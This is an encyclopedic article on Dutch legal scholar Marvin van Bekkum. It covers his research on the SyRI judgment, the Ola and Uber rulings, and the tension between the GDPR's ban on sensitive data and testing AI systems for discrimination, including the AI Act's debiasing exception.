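# Marvin van Bekkum: legal scholar of AI, data protection and discrimination

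## Education, first publications and place at Radboud University

Marvin van Bekkum is a Dutch lawyer and computer scientist who studies how European law deals with discrimination by AI systems, especially in insurance. Much of his work concerns a practical difficulty in detecting such discrimination. An organisation needs data on people's ethnicity to check whether its AI system disadvantages people of a certain ethnicity, but European data protection law in principle forbids it to use such data.

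He works at Radboud University in Nijmegen. On 1 May 2026 his staff page, *M.S.L. van Bekkum (Marvin)*, listed him as a lecturer in the Digital Security group and a doctoral candidate. He defended his dissertation ten days later. The lectureship is his last documented post.

Van Bekkum earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Radboud in both Dutch law, with a specialisation in civil law, and computing science, with a specialisation in cyber security, according to the curriculum vitae in his dissertation, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Before his doctorate he did an internship with Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who then became one of his two supervisors. The other was Tom Heskes, who works on machine learning.

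Zuiderveen Borgesius has been professor of ICT and law since 2019. His staff page, Radboud University's *Prof. F.J. Zuiderveen Borgesius (Frederik)*, lists three affiliations: the law faculty, the Institute for Computing and Information Sciences (iCIS) and iHub, the university's interdisciplinary hub on digitalisation and society. Van Bekkum's doctorate was based at the last two. iCIS paid for it, and the notice of the defence, Radboud University's *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence*, places it at that institute, in the Faculty of Science. The dissertation is largely legal analysis, and in his acknowledgements van Bekkum thanks the computer science institute for its enthusiasm about research so unlike its usual work. At iHub he had colleagues from law, philosophy, anthropology, economics and the social sciences who also study automated decisions.

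He has reviewed papers for law journals, including *Computer Law & Security Review* and *International Data Privacy Law*, and for the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading venue for research on discrimination by algorithms.

### The legal background

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, has applied since 2018. It covers almost anything an organisation can do with information about an identifiable person. The organisation needs a specified purpose for the data (purpose limitation), may use no more than that purpose requires (data minimisation), and must be open with people about what it does. Article 9(1) also bans using "special categories" of data, which lawyers often call sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

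Non-discrimination law deals with unequal treatment linked to protected characteristics, such as ethnicity and gender, regardless of what data were used. These characteristics partly overlap with the GDPR's special categories of data, which include ethnicity but not gender. *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) introduces the field to non-lawyers.

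Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an insurer turns down an applicant because of her ethnicity. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Intention is irrelevant. An insurer that charges more in postal codes where mostly people with a migration background live may have to justify its prices, even if it never considered ethnicity.

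The postal code in this example is a proxy, a neutral-looking attribute that correlates with a protected characteristic. Proxies are the main reason why removing ethnicity from a dataset does not remove the risk of discrimination. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) illustrate this in *Sensitive data, AI discrimination and the GDPR*, slides for a legal training course, with a Dutch education agency system that used age, education and the distance between a student's address and that of the parents. Each of these attributes can "hide" ethnicity. They propose trying to predict ethnicity from the three attributes, separately and in combination. If the prediction succeeds, the attributes carry information about ethnicity. The test requires ethnicity data on at least some of the students, so the tester again has to deal with Article 9(1).

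In the Radboud University interview *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum points out that non-discrimination law does not protect a characteristic such as a house number, but customers may resent paying more because of it. He uses the term "unfair differentiation" for unequal treatment that is based on characteristics the law does not protect but that people may still feel is unfair.

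The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI. It bans a few uses and lists others as high-risk, including setting prices for life and health insurance. High-risk systems carry the strictest duties short of a ban. Most of those duties fall on the provider, who develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service. The deployer, who uses the system, has fewer. How these duties relate to older law is partly unsettled. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, argues that the rules for high-risk systems may refer both to traditional non-discrimination law and to computer scientists' measures of fairness. The Act also contains a debiasing exception, which conditionally permits the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Van Bekkum later wrote a paper of his own on this exception.

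### The SyRI paper

Van Bekkum published his first journal article, *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, with Zuiderveen Borgesius in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The article reconstructed how the Dutch state's *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (SyRI) worked and analysed the court ruling against the state that ended it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius declared that they had contributed equally.

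SyRI linked the files of Dutch public bodies to find people who might be committing fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes. The tax authority, the police, the public prosecutor, several welfare agencies and some municipalities could take part. In 2014, the Data Protection Authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, objected that the proposal hardly limited the personal data involved, but Parliament adopted it without debate.

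For each project, the participating bodies and the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment first agreed on a risk model, a set of indicators of possible fraud. The bodies then sent their data to a foundation called the Inlichtingenbureau (Information Bureau). The bureau replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes and kept the key in a separate file. An algorithm compared the coded data with the indicators and produced a list of suspicious codes. The bureau used the key to turn these back into names and sent those people's details to the ministry. The ministry looked for connections between the hits, and the participating bodies received notifications about people worth investigating.

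The government gave a few examples of indicators. Two people who live together but register at different addresses may be claiming too much, since couples who live apart can claim more. A bank balance that rises sharply within a year may point to concealed assets, and so may owning several garages and having owned several vehicles. The state disclosed very little else. It kept the risk models, the algorithm and the ministry's method for connecting hits secret, even from Parliament and the judges, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to escape detection.

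Two well-known writers and six organisations, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists (NJCM) and the trade union confederation FNV, sued the state. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life. Zuiderveen Borgesius disclosed in the article that he sat on the editorial board of the NJCM's journal.

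Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the state could justify the interference. It accepted the aim of fighting fraud, because social security is a pillar of Dutch society, and agreed that the state may use new technology for this. But an interference must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which requires a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. The court found that the legislation failed this test, mainly because of secrecy. The law did not indicate which facts could justify marking someone as an increased risk, and it did not require the state to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them. The court therefore could not verify that the intrusion was proportionate.

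The court also found that the law allowed 17 categories of data, each potentially large, so almost any personal data could be analysed, which conflicted with purpose limitation and data minimisation. The state had not assessed the data protection risks of the individual projects. The court saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on bias, for instance against people with a low income or an immigration background, especially because the state had used it only in poor neighbourhoods.

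Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius agreed with the outcome and called the state's silence towards the court disturbing. They found the route "a tad strange". The court took its principles largely from the GDPR, but used them to interpret the Convention instead of testing the legislation against the GDPR itself. The authors suggest possible explanations: a human right makes a stronger impression than a technical regulation, the claimants had built their case on Article 8, and some fraud investigations may fall under separate rules for the police. (The Dutch constitution was no alternative, since it forbids judges to test Acts of Parliament against it.)

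They also corrected the court on two points, neither of which affected the result. The court had written that the right to private life includes the protection of personal data, but the two rights only overlap. For example, data protection law covers a phone book, even if being listed in it doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, and a stalker who follows someone in the street may violate their private life without processing any data. The court had also assumed that the Convention protects personal data at least as well as EU law does, but it protects them less.

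They were cautious about the ruling's reach. The state did not appeal and gave up SyRI, which apparently had never found much fraud. But the court had judged one system, largely on its opacity, and they thought a similar system might survive if the state were more open about it. They expected more from indirect effects, such as public debate and more careful legislators, but added that it was too early to tell. This reading seems right. The judges could identify a risk of discrimination, but because the models were secret, nobody in the courtroom could check whether SyRI had in fact disadvantaged people with a migration background. Publishing the indicators would have helped only in part, because checking this would also have required data on who has such a background.

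### The Ola and Uber post

On 28 April 2021, a few months before the SyRI paper, van Bekkum published a shorter piece on the blog *EU Law Analysis* with Zuiderveen Borgesius and Raphaël Gellert, an assistant professor of law at iHub. *The Ola & Uber judgments* discussed three rulings from March 2021 on demands by drivers for the two ride-hailing companies for insight into the software used to manage them.

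Article 22 of the GDPR in principle prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as for decisions necessary for a contract. When a company makes such decisions, Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which some scholars call a right to an explanation. A driver therefore had to show that a decision was fully automated and had serious effects.

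Most of the claims failed on one of these points. The Amsterdam District Court found that Uber's matching of drivers and passengers did not affect drivers seriously enough, and neither did Ola's earnings profiles, irregularity detection and assignment of trips. Ola's penalties did, because drivers lost money when the company's software marked a ride as invalid, which affected their rights under the contract. Ola therefore had to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand it and check whether it was correct and lawful. As far as the three authors knew, no court in Europe had recognised such a right before. They admitted that they, like many scholars, had expected these provisions to have no practical effect.

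In the third case, drivers challenged being blocked from Uber's app. Uber stated that a team of employees made these decisions after its software flagged possible fraud. The drivers did not dispute this, and under Dutch civil procedure an undisputed statement counts as proven. The court therefore found that the decisions were not fully automated and that the drivers had no right to an explanation. Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut, but noted that European data protection authorities regard a decision as fully automated if employees approve it without meaningful review.

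The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided for the drivers on 4 April 2023, the date WageIndicator's *April 2023* gives for the Ola ruling, and the rubber-stamping point was decisive. Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, reported that the judges found Uber's human reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act" and treated the decisions as solely automated. The post's reading of the third case therefore stood for two years, while its main claim, that courts would start to enforce the right to an explanation, has held up well.

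The authors had also asked what counts as a sufficient explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed that question in an Austrian case in which the credit-rating firm D&B had withheld information as a trade secret, according to Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets*. In February 2025 the Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the company claims a trade secret, a supervisory authority or a court must weigh the interests on both sides.

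The three authors also stressed in the post that the GDPR aims to protect fairness in general, including protection against discrimination, and not only privacy. This remark matters more for van Bekkum's later work, because his next project was about a situation in which the GDPR may hinder that aim.

### Division of labour

Van Bekkum wrote most of his papers with Zuiderveen Borgesius. His dissertation shows whose arguments are in the four papers that form its core, with a table of contributions for each.

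Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius together developed the idea, method and analysis for the overview of AI in insurance. Van Bekkum wrote the first draft alone, and Heskes joined them for the revision. Van Bekkum is the sole author of the paper on the AI Act's debiasing exception, then in Article 10(5), and he thanks his supervisors and three others in it.

The survey on what Dutch people find fair in insurance has six authors. Gabi Schaap and Iris van Ooijen collected the data and did the statistical analysis. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conceived the study, wrote the first draft and share first authorship. All four worked on the method. In his dissertation's abstract, van Bekkum writes that he "conducted a survey", which is shorthand for this joint work.

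The paper on sensitive data and the GDPR, the earliest of the four, also has van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius as joint first authors. They shared every stage of the work, from the idea to the final edit, except the figure, which van Bekkum made.

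## Whether the GDPR blocks tests for discrimination, 2022 to 2023

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius examined the conflict between Article 9(1) of the GDPR and tests for discrimination in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, a 2022 preprint published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2023. They concluded that the GDPR's rules on sensitive data hinder the prevention of discrimination by AI in most circumstances, and discussed arguments for and against a new exception that would allow the use of such data for tests. Later in 2023 they published a shorter Dutch version, *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*.

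The problem was already known. Žliobaitė and Custers argued in 2016 that avoiding discrimination in data-driven decisions may require sensitive data, and the lawyer Lokke Moerel wrote in 2018 that developers of fair algorithms had to get rid of the taboo on collecting ethnic data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the GDPR contains no specific EU-level exemption for detecting bias. The 2023 paper added an analysis of each possible exception and an overview of arguments previously scattered across several disciplines.

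### Why a test needs ethnicity data

An AI system can learn to discriminate from its training data. If an employer's staff used to turn down women, a system trained on their decisions may do the same. Amazon reportedly had this problem with a recruitment tool, which it abandoned before using it for real decisions. Removing gender from the data doesn't help if proxies remain, and a system may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody notices.

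The paper gives the example of an employer whose system picks the fifty best application letters out of thousands. Half of the applicants have an immigrant background, but none of the fifty selected applicants do. That would be a reason to investigate, but the employer can only see the pattern if it has data on the applicants' backgrounds.

In his later solo paper on the AI Act, van Bekkum worked out the student-grant example that also appears in his training slides. A government agency pays a higher grant to students who live away from home, and uses an AI system to find students who only pretend to have moved out. The agency can first calculate how strongly each of its three factors (type of education, age and distance from the parental home) correlates with ethnicity, then try the prediction test from the slides. Factors that reveal little about ethnicity separately may reveal a lot together.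 Public statistics on ethnicity by postal code probably can't replace data on the grant recipients, since they describe everyone in an area.

He called the example fictional but based it on an audit of DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. From 2012 to 2023, DUO scored more than 350,000 students using a simple set of rules, without machine learning. Students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents, and staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), DUO had no proper justification for some of the higher scores and failed to evaluate how the algorithm worked.

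The first evidence came from a survey by journalists, in which 32 lawyers reported on 376 court cases about alleged grant fraud. The lawyers said that the student had a migrant background in 367 of them, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). The survey couldn't show whether the algorithm was to blame, because DUO's staff also selected students by hand and not every student goes to court. DUO had no data on its students' origin. Algorithm Audit, the foundation that investigated the system for DUO, attributes this to the GDPR in *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*. Until better data became available, investigators had to rely on last names and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

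In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided aggregate figures on the origin of more than 300,000 students. Algorithm Audit analysed these figures and found that the risk profile was biased against students with a non-European migration background and that the manual selection reinforced the bias. The education minister apologised and later announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. A Dutch court ruled that evidence from such a discriminatory check is invalid.

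In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether an auditor could have found the bias without data on origin. They ran a clustering algorithm on data from 214,599 students from 2014. It repeatedly split the group in which the risk classifications varied most, producing three groups. They used the figures from Statistics Netherlands only afterwards, to estimate how many students in each group had a non-European migration background.

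| Group found by the algorithm | Students | Classified as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University students, typically living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The method finds groups that deserve a closer look, but the risk percentages alone show only that DUO's rules singled out vocational students who lived near their parents, as the rules were designed to do. The link with migration background appears only in the last column, for which the auditors needed data on origin. Holstege and colleagues accept that their tool cannot establish prohibited discrimination by itself. Their audit therefore supports van Bekkum's point more than it weakens it.

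### The ban in Article 9(1)

Article 9(1) of the GDPR covers data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Because of the word "revealing", an employer that doesn't ask applicants for their ethnicity isn't allowed to infer it from other data either.

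The EU's non-discrimination directives protect six characteristics, and four of them are also sensitive data: disability, religion or belief, ethnicity, and sexual orientation. The other two, age and gender, normally fall outside the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data, so an employer testing for discrimination against women has to meet only the GDPR's ordinary requirements. The GDPR also classes political opinions, trade union membership, and genetic and biometric data as sensitive, but the directives do not cover them.

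The overlap arises because the stricter rules for sensitive data are partly meant to prevent discrimination. In 1973 the Council of Europe, an international human rights organisation, already advised against recording information that might lead to "unfair discrimination". In the Dutch version, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore object to describing the problem as a conflict between privacy and non-discrimination. A database of people's ethnicities can help an organisation detect discrimination, but someone can also use it to discriminate.

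### Consent and the other exceptions

Article 9(2) lists exceptions to the ban, and the obvious candidate is explicit consent, which must be specific, informed and freely given. Applicants who fear that refusing will lose them the job cannot consent freely. The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's data protection authorities cooperate, considers consent between employees and employers problematic for this reason. The paper considers whether the employer could instead wait until it has filled the position and then ask the rejected applicants. But employers may find it awkward to ask people about their ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and if too many applicants refuse, the sample is no longer representative.

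Consent may still work where the organisation has no such power over people. Refusals remain a problem, though, and could be a serious one if people who expect discrimination are also the most reluctant to hand over their data.

The authors found four other exceptions that might be relevant:

- The exception for employment and social security law requires a specific law or collective agreement. Dutch law, for example, allows employers to use health data when they help a sick employee return to work, but not to test AI systems.
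- The exception for legal claims applies to concrete cases. An organisation cannot use it to collect data about thousands of people because someone might sue one day.
- The exception for a substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law.
- So does the exception for research and statistics.

The authors knew of no law in the EU that provided such a basis for testing AI systems. The United Kingdom had one, but it had left the EU. They mentioned a Finnish duty to assess equality, but did not know whether lawmakers had meant it for AI. While the GDPR was being drafted, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency suggested that it state explicitly that organisations may collect sensitive data to combat discrimination, but the EU did not adopt the suggestion. An organisation that can rely on an exception still needs a separate legal ground for using the data and has to comply with the rest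 of the GDPR.

This conclusion contradicted several non-discrimination scholars, who had suggested that data protection law does not block such tests. One of them saw a need to "myth bust" the idea that it does. The authors looked for a detailed argument supporting these scholars' view and found none. Their own reading is more convincing because it goes through the exceptions one by one. Some tests are still legal under this reading. DUO's auditors, for example, could work with aggregate figures because a statistics office already held the underlying data.

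### Arguments for and against a new exception

The main argument for an exception is that organisations could check their own systems for discrimination and correct them or stop using them. Supervisory authorities could also inspect those systems more easily, as could researchers if organisations share their data. The DUO case shows a limit to this argument, because an exception would allow testing without requiring it, and DUO had failed to evaluate its algorithm at all.

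A second argument is that people may trust an organisation more if they know it tests for discrimination. Against an exception, the authors mention that people may trust an organisation more if it doesn't collect their sensitive data. They consider neither argument strong.

One of the more serious objections is to storing the data at all. Many people feel uneasy when an organisation keeps data on their religion or sexual orientation, even if nobody looks at it. The EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights accept that merely storing personal data can interfere with fundamental rights. Safeguards can reduce the amount of data and the storage time, but they do not fully answer this objection, because a test requires someone to hold the data for at least a while.

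Stored data can also leak or be used for new purposes. A company might use data on sexual orientation for personalised marketing, and the police might demand access. The paper gives the Dutch population register as an extreme example. The register included people's religion and ethnicity, which made it easy for the Nazi occupiers to find Jewish people. Security measures help against hackers, but much less against a government that can order an organisation to hand over its data.

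Organisations might also abuse an exception by collecting large amounts of sensitive data and claiming they need it to fight discrimination. The paper cites a warning by Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses that debiasing could lead to more surveillance of the groups it should protect. Its answer to these risks is to keep the exception narrow.

The last objection is that the data might be of little use because debiasing techniques were still at an early stage. In interview studies from 2019 and 2021, practitioners reported that data on ethnicity were often inaccurate, for instance because another party had collected them for a different purpose, and that they did not always know which groups to check. The authors therefore found it "questionable" whether an exception was justified at the time, but added that the case for one would become stronger as techniques improved. This objection seems stronger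 for correcting bias than for detecting it. In the DUO case, the auditors mainly had to compare percentages, and an organisation that can't repair its system can still stop using it.

### Possible safeguards

The European Commission had proposed an exception in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, and the authors used it to illustrate possible safeguards. It applied only to providers of high-risk systems, only where the use of sensitive data was "strictly necessary", and only with "appropriate safeguards". The authors supported limits of this kind, but objected that the draft seemed to let the provider decide which safeguards were appropriate. (The EU later enacted a version with more detailed conditions.)

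They also discussed alternatives outside the draft. An organisation could turn the real data into a synthetic dataset of artificial people with roughly the same distribution of characteristics, then delete the original. It would still have to collect the real data first, and the gain in privacy and the loss in usefulness are hard to predict.

Another option is for a trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, to store the data and carry out the test. Using secure multi-party computation, the office and the organisation could calculate the result together without the office seeing the AI system or the organisation seeing the sensitive data. The authors doubted whether such arrangements would be practical and affordable. A year later Statistics Netherlands did something similar for DUO, without the advanced cryptography. DUO supplied the students' citizen service numbers and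 risk categories, and received only totals per group. But DUO was a public body with a nationwide dataset and was facing a political scandal, so its experience is weak evidence that the approach would work for an ordinary company that wants to test a recruitment tool.

### The authors' position and the reception of the paper

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius took a clear position on the law as it stood, but not on whether lawmakers should change it. In January 2023, they described the year they spent on the paper in *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination*, a summary for privacy professionals. They wrote that they sometimes thought an exception was a good idea, until one of them slept on it and called the other to say that the risks were too high. They called the choice a political decision, and added in the Dutch version that academics like themselves should not make it because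 it needs democratic legitimacy. In his dissertation, van Bekkum writes that he "could not take a strong stance" because the arguments were balanced.

They leaned somewhat towards caution, though. They had doubts about the state of debiasing, and in the Dutch version they warned that care was needed with an exception, even one meant to prevent discrimination. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet drew a firmer conclusion from the same problem. In *Fairness versus Privacy*, they cite the paper for the point that the GDPR might prohibit the use of sensitive data, but argue that society needs legal and secure ways to use real sensitive data in research on detecting bias. They answer the objection that the techniques are immature by arguing that researchers cannot improve or validate their methods without such data. This is a good point, since the methods may not improve if lawmakers wait for better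 ones before allowing access to the data. The 2023 paper doesn't really deal with it.

Van Bekkum also presented the paper to regulators and officials, including at the Privacy Research Day of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, on 14 June 2023. In his slides, *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), he described the arguments as "more or less balanced" and noted that no perfect safeguards exist. The dissertation also lists presentations to the Dutch data protection authority and the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and an opening contribution at a conference of the Meijers Committee, a group of Dutch legal experts that comments on EU legislation. On 2 June 2025 he discussed the subject again in a course at the Academy of European Law, which trains legal practitioners. By then the AI Act contained an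 exception, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius still described the measures for testing AI as immature.

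## The AI Act's exception for debiasing, 2024 to 2026

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius had left it to politicians to decide whether the ban on using sensitive data needed a new exception. In 2024 the EU created one. Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk AI systems, under certain conditions, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum gave their first impressions of the exception in *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* in February 2024, before the final vote. They found the text considerably better than the Commission's 2021 draft because it was narrower and contained more safeguards. Van Bekkum analysed the exception more fully in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, which he wrote alone and posted as a preprint in October 2024. The final version appeared in 2025 in *Computer Law & Security Review* (volume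 56, article 106115) and became Chapter IV of his dissertation. As far as he knew, nobody had analysed the exception in depth before.

In July 2026 the EU replaced Article 10(5) with a wider provision, so parts of the paper now describe earlier law. Most of its analysis still applies, because the new provision kept the old conditions.

### The exception and its six conditions

The AI Act's exception builds on Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR, the exception for substantial public interest, which needs a basis in EU or national law. That law must be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection, and contain suitable and specific safeguards. Article 10(5) of the AI Act was such a law. Van Bekkum acknowledges that, strictly speaking, it therefore implemented an existing exception, but he still calls it an exception because providers could not have used Article 9(2)(g)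 without it.

A provider could use sensitive data only if it met all six of these conditions:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy protection, such as replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation).
- Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can access the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
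- The provider does not pass the data to other parties or let them access it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

### Which systems and organisations it covered

The exception applied only to software that counts as an AI system under the Act. The most important criterion is whether the software "infers" how to produce its output. The Act's recitals exclude simpler traditional software, and van Bekkum gives the sum function in Excel as an example. Systems that follow rules written by programmers also seem to fall outside the definition in principle, but he thinks some may qualify depending on context. Providers have to work out for themselves whether their software qualifies, so he asked the EU's AI bodies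 for concrete examples.

This uncertainty affects his main example. In the paper, the agency that checks student grants uses an AI system, but the real agency, DUO, used a simple set of rules without machine learning. It is therefore doubtful whether DUO could have relied on the exception. He notes that governments in particular use mainly rule-based systems, so the same doubt may arise for many public bodies.

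The system also had to be high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it falls under certain existing EU product rules or because the Act lists its use in an area such as education, employment, essential services or law enforcement. Van Bekkum expected many systems to qualify in practice. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk category, but not if they profile people, which they often do.

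In September 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the Dutch dating app Breeze was both allowed and obliged to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. The exception would not have given Breeze access to the ethnicity data it needed, however, because dating apps are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum expected that asking users for consent would not work here either, because too many would refuse.

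Finally, only providers could use the exception. Van Bekkum explains the division of roles using the OECD's stages in the life of an AI system. The provider is mostly responsible for planning, collecting data, and building and testing the model. The deployer is responsible for using and monitoring the system. A company that only rented a finished system therefore could not collect sensitive data to test it.

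A deployer becomes a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Van Bekkum writes, not quite correctly, that the Act does not define the term. But his practical point holds, because the definition does not settle whether a small insurer becomes a provider when it fine-tunes a large company's model on its own customers' data.

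### Which biases count

Article 10(5) referred to a duty elsewhere in Article 10 that requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing datasets for possible biases and take appropriate measures against them. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider could use sensitive data only as far as this duty required. The provider could use such data to examine the datasets it used to develop the system, but not to look for biases that arise from the model itself or from using the system in a different context.

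The Act does not define "bias". Van Bekkum considers three possible meanings: an error in a calculation, such as the software error that distorted the allocation of seats after the 2024 state election in Saxony; a dataset in which one group is overrepresented; and a neutral system with an unbalanced group of users, such as a dating app with few users of a certain ethnicity. All three could fall under the Act's wording, but he thinks the second fits the exception best.

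Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act covers biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. This conflicts with a sentence in the abstract of van Bekkum's dissertation, which says that the Act "focuses only on bias that leads to illegal discrimination". The last paragraph of the abstract says instead that the law focuses "mainly" on illegal discrimination. Chapter IV is more accurate. In a footnote to section 4.3, van Bekkum points out that the provision also names health, safety and fundamental rights and "could be much broader". He concentrates on discrimination because the recitals give its prevention as the aim of the exception. The concluding chapter also quotes the full wording, but then paraphrases it as a duty to act against biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

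The word "only" would be wrong here, though "mainly" is defensible. Suppose a developer trains a medical system mostly on data from patients at city hospitals, and it works less well for people in the countryside. Living in the countryside is not a protected characteristic, but the provider has to deal with the bias because it may damage people's health.

The error matters because van Bekkum uses the claim to argue that the Act does not oblige insurers to address unfair differentiation. His argument still holds for most of his examples, such as a higher premium for a certain house number, which hardly threatens anyone's health or fundamental rights. It is less certain to hold for a system that prices poor people out of health insurance.

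In their 2024 article, Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum had already given the provision a broader reading than the one in the abstract, though they doubted that lawmakers wanted it to cover every bias. They thought a provider should not, for example, process data on trade union membership to remove all possible unfairness, except in very specific employment contexts. They asked regulators for guidance on this.

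### Strict necessity and the rest of the GDPR

The provider could use sensitive data only where this was "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets the phrase using rulings of the EU's Court of Justice on data protection. In *Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients, the Court found a measure unnecessary because less intrusive measures would also have been effective. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive on storing telecommunications data, partly because the directive lacked precise limits.

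He draws three conclusions from these rulings. The provider has to specify in advance which biases it is looking for, how removing them would prevent discrimination and why its method is the least intrusive. It should reduce the amount of sensitive data it uses if it can, for instance by testing a sample and deleting the rest. It also has to consider that the risk of a data breach grows the longer it keeps the data.

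He expected providers to struggle most with the first of these. Providers can measure bias in numbers, but whether a difference amounts to discrimination depends on the circumstances, and the Act does not specify how the two relate. A provider therefore has to prove that it needs the data for a goal that nobody has defined precisely.

Van Bekkum thinks the ban on sharing data still allows a provider to receive data, at least in anonymised form, from a party that collected them lawfully, such as a national statistics office. The ban prevents providers from setting up a platform for sharing sensitive data and, read literally, would also prevent them from giving their data to an outside auditor.

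Under the Act, synthetic data is preferable to real sensitive data, but van Bekkum thinks providers could also use the exception to collect the real sample from which they generate synthetic data. He also criticises the Act for mentioning synthetic and anonymised data together, as if synthetic data could never be traced to a person.

The GDPR still applies, so the data must be accurate, but it is unclear what accuracy means for ethnicity. The Court of Justice has held that a single criterion cannot determine someone's ethnic origin. An organisation can either ask people how they identify or classify them by fixed criteria, and the two methods may produce different groups. Van Bekkum knew of no best practice, but considered both methods compatible with human rights.

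For the separate legal ground that the GDPR requires, he goes through four candidates in Article 6:

- **Consent** is often invalid because of the provider's power over people.
- **A task in the public interest** seems meant mainly for public bodies.
- **A legitimate interest** can include protecting people from discrimination, but the organisation has to inform them and let them object. If too many object, the data are no longer representative.
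- **A legal obligation** works for public and private organisations alike. He finds it the most plausible ground, since the Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets.

### His verdict on Article 10(5)

Van Bekkum concluded that the exception was useful for providers who wanted to test their datasets during development, but was no "silver bullet". He discussed three limitations.

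The first problem was that deployers could not use the exception. He gives the example of a Greek company that rents out a recruitment system to an employer in the Netherlands. The Greek developer may not know which groups apply for jobs there, and even the meaning of "ethnicity" differs between countries. The Dutch employer knows more about its applicants, but was not allowed to collect the sensitive data, and the developer could not share its own. Organisations that developed their own systems did not have this problem, since they had the data and knew how they would use the system.

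Van Bekkum wanted providers and deployers to cooperate, and suggested that this could count as an appropriate safeguard. In a revised version of the preprint, he called for "mandatory" cooperation. He dropped that word in the final text and called cooperation essential.

The second limitation was that the exception covered only datasets. Breeze recommended people based on likes from similar users, so a bias could come from the users or from the algorithm. Advertising to attract more users of certain ethnicities or changing how the app shows people to each other might help, but neither corrects a dataset. Van Bekkum believed the restriction was deliberate. The exception mentioned detecting and correcting bias but not monitoring it, and he inferred that lawmakers wanted to stop providers from continuously processing sensitive data while a system was in use. The Commission's 2021 draft did include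 monitoring, which supports his inference.

His third objection was that the Act did not specify which biases providers must address, or how. He saw reasons to keep the duty general, since bias depends on context, but feared smaller providers would lack the knowledge to apply it. Supervisory authorities could give guidance, and the Commission had already asked Europe's standards organisations for a standard that covers bias and proxy discrimination.

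Despite these objections, he was more positive than in 2023. He praised lawmakers for one of the first attempts anywhere to balance data protection and non-discrimination in debiasing, and wrote that developers with access to sensitive data could perhaps have prevented many past scandals. The claim about scandals is optimistic, given that DUO had failed to evaluate its algorithm.

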